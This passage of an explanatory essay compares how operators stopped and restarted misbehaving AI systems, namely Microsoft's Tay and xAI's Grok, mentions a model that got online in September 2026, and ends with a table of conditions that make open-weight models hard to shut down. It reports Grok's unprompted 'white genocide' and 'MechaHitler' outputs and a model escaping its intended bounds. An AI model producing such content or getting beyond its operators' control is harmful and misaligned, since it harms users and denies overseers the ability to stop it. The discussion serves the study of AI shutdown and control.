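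Competition makes it harder for a company to pause alone. Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff, but Siddiqui thought rival labs might find it hard to agree. Even publicly supporting a slowdown carries a legal risk. Altman had backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development while safeguards caught up, and TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

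Operators can often remove a faulty change and keep the rest of the service running, which is less disruptive than a full stop. xAI did roughly this with Grok. It works when the fault came with a recent update, as Grok's did, and the operator knows which one. It would not have helped Microsoft on Tay's first day, because Tay had no earlier public version to restore.

### Keeping a stopped system stopped

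Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, when it was supposed to be off. This resembles the start of Grok's trouble more than its end, because that trouble began when an update restored old instructions that were supposed to be out of use. In both cases, the company had stopped using something but had not made sure it couldn't be brought back by accident.

Developers have good reasons to keep a system they have withdrawn. They may need to run it to find the fault or test a repair, and Microsoft could hardly have fixed Tay without switching it on. But someone then has to make sure the test version can't reach the public. Users may also want the old system back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days of removing it in August 2025, after users protested.

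OpenAI was stricter with the model that got online in September 2026. It will not resume training that model and plans a new training run with further changes to improve behaviour. Control Room also makes an accidental restart less likely, because a model needs working permission to produce any output. If Tay had needed such permission to post, it would probably not have posted on 30 March, unless the engineers had also given their test version permission.

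xAI always meant to bring Grok back, so its return was not a failure of the switch-off. It matters more whether the repairs lasted. In May 2025 Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions and promised to have people monitor its answers around the clock. Less than two months later, a different change to the instructions produced "MechaHitler".

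An open-weight model is harder to stop than either chatbot on most of the six conditions:

| Condition | Tay, March 2016 | Grok, July 2025 | An open-weight model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is visible | Yes, in public tweets | Yes, in public posts on X | Only if the people running a copy notice it or its output becomes public |
| One operator controls the system | Yes, although it posted through other companies' services | Yes, and xAI also owned X | No, everyone with a copy controls that copy |
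| No copies run elsewhere | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Yes for the faulty version, as far as anyone knows | No, and the developer can't recall them |
| Few people depend on it | Yes | No, but private chat kept working | Varies, and the developer may not know |
| Stopping it costs little | Yes | Yes for a pause in public replies, no for a full shutdown | Often yes for one copy, but no payment can guarantee stopping all of them |
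| Once stopped, it stays stopped | No, Microsoft reactivated it by accident | Not tested, because xAI restored it on purpose | No, anyone with the files can start it again |
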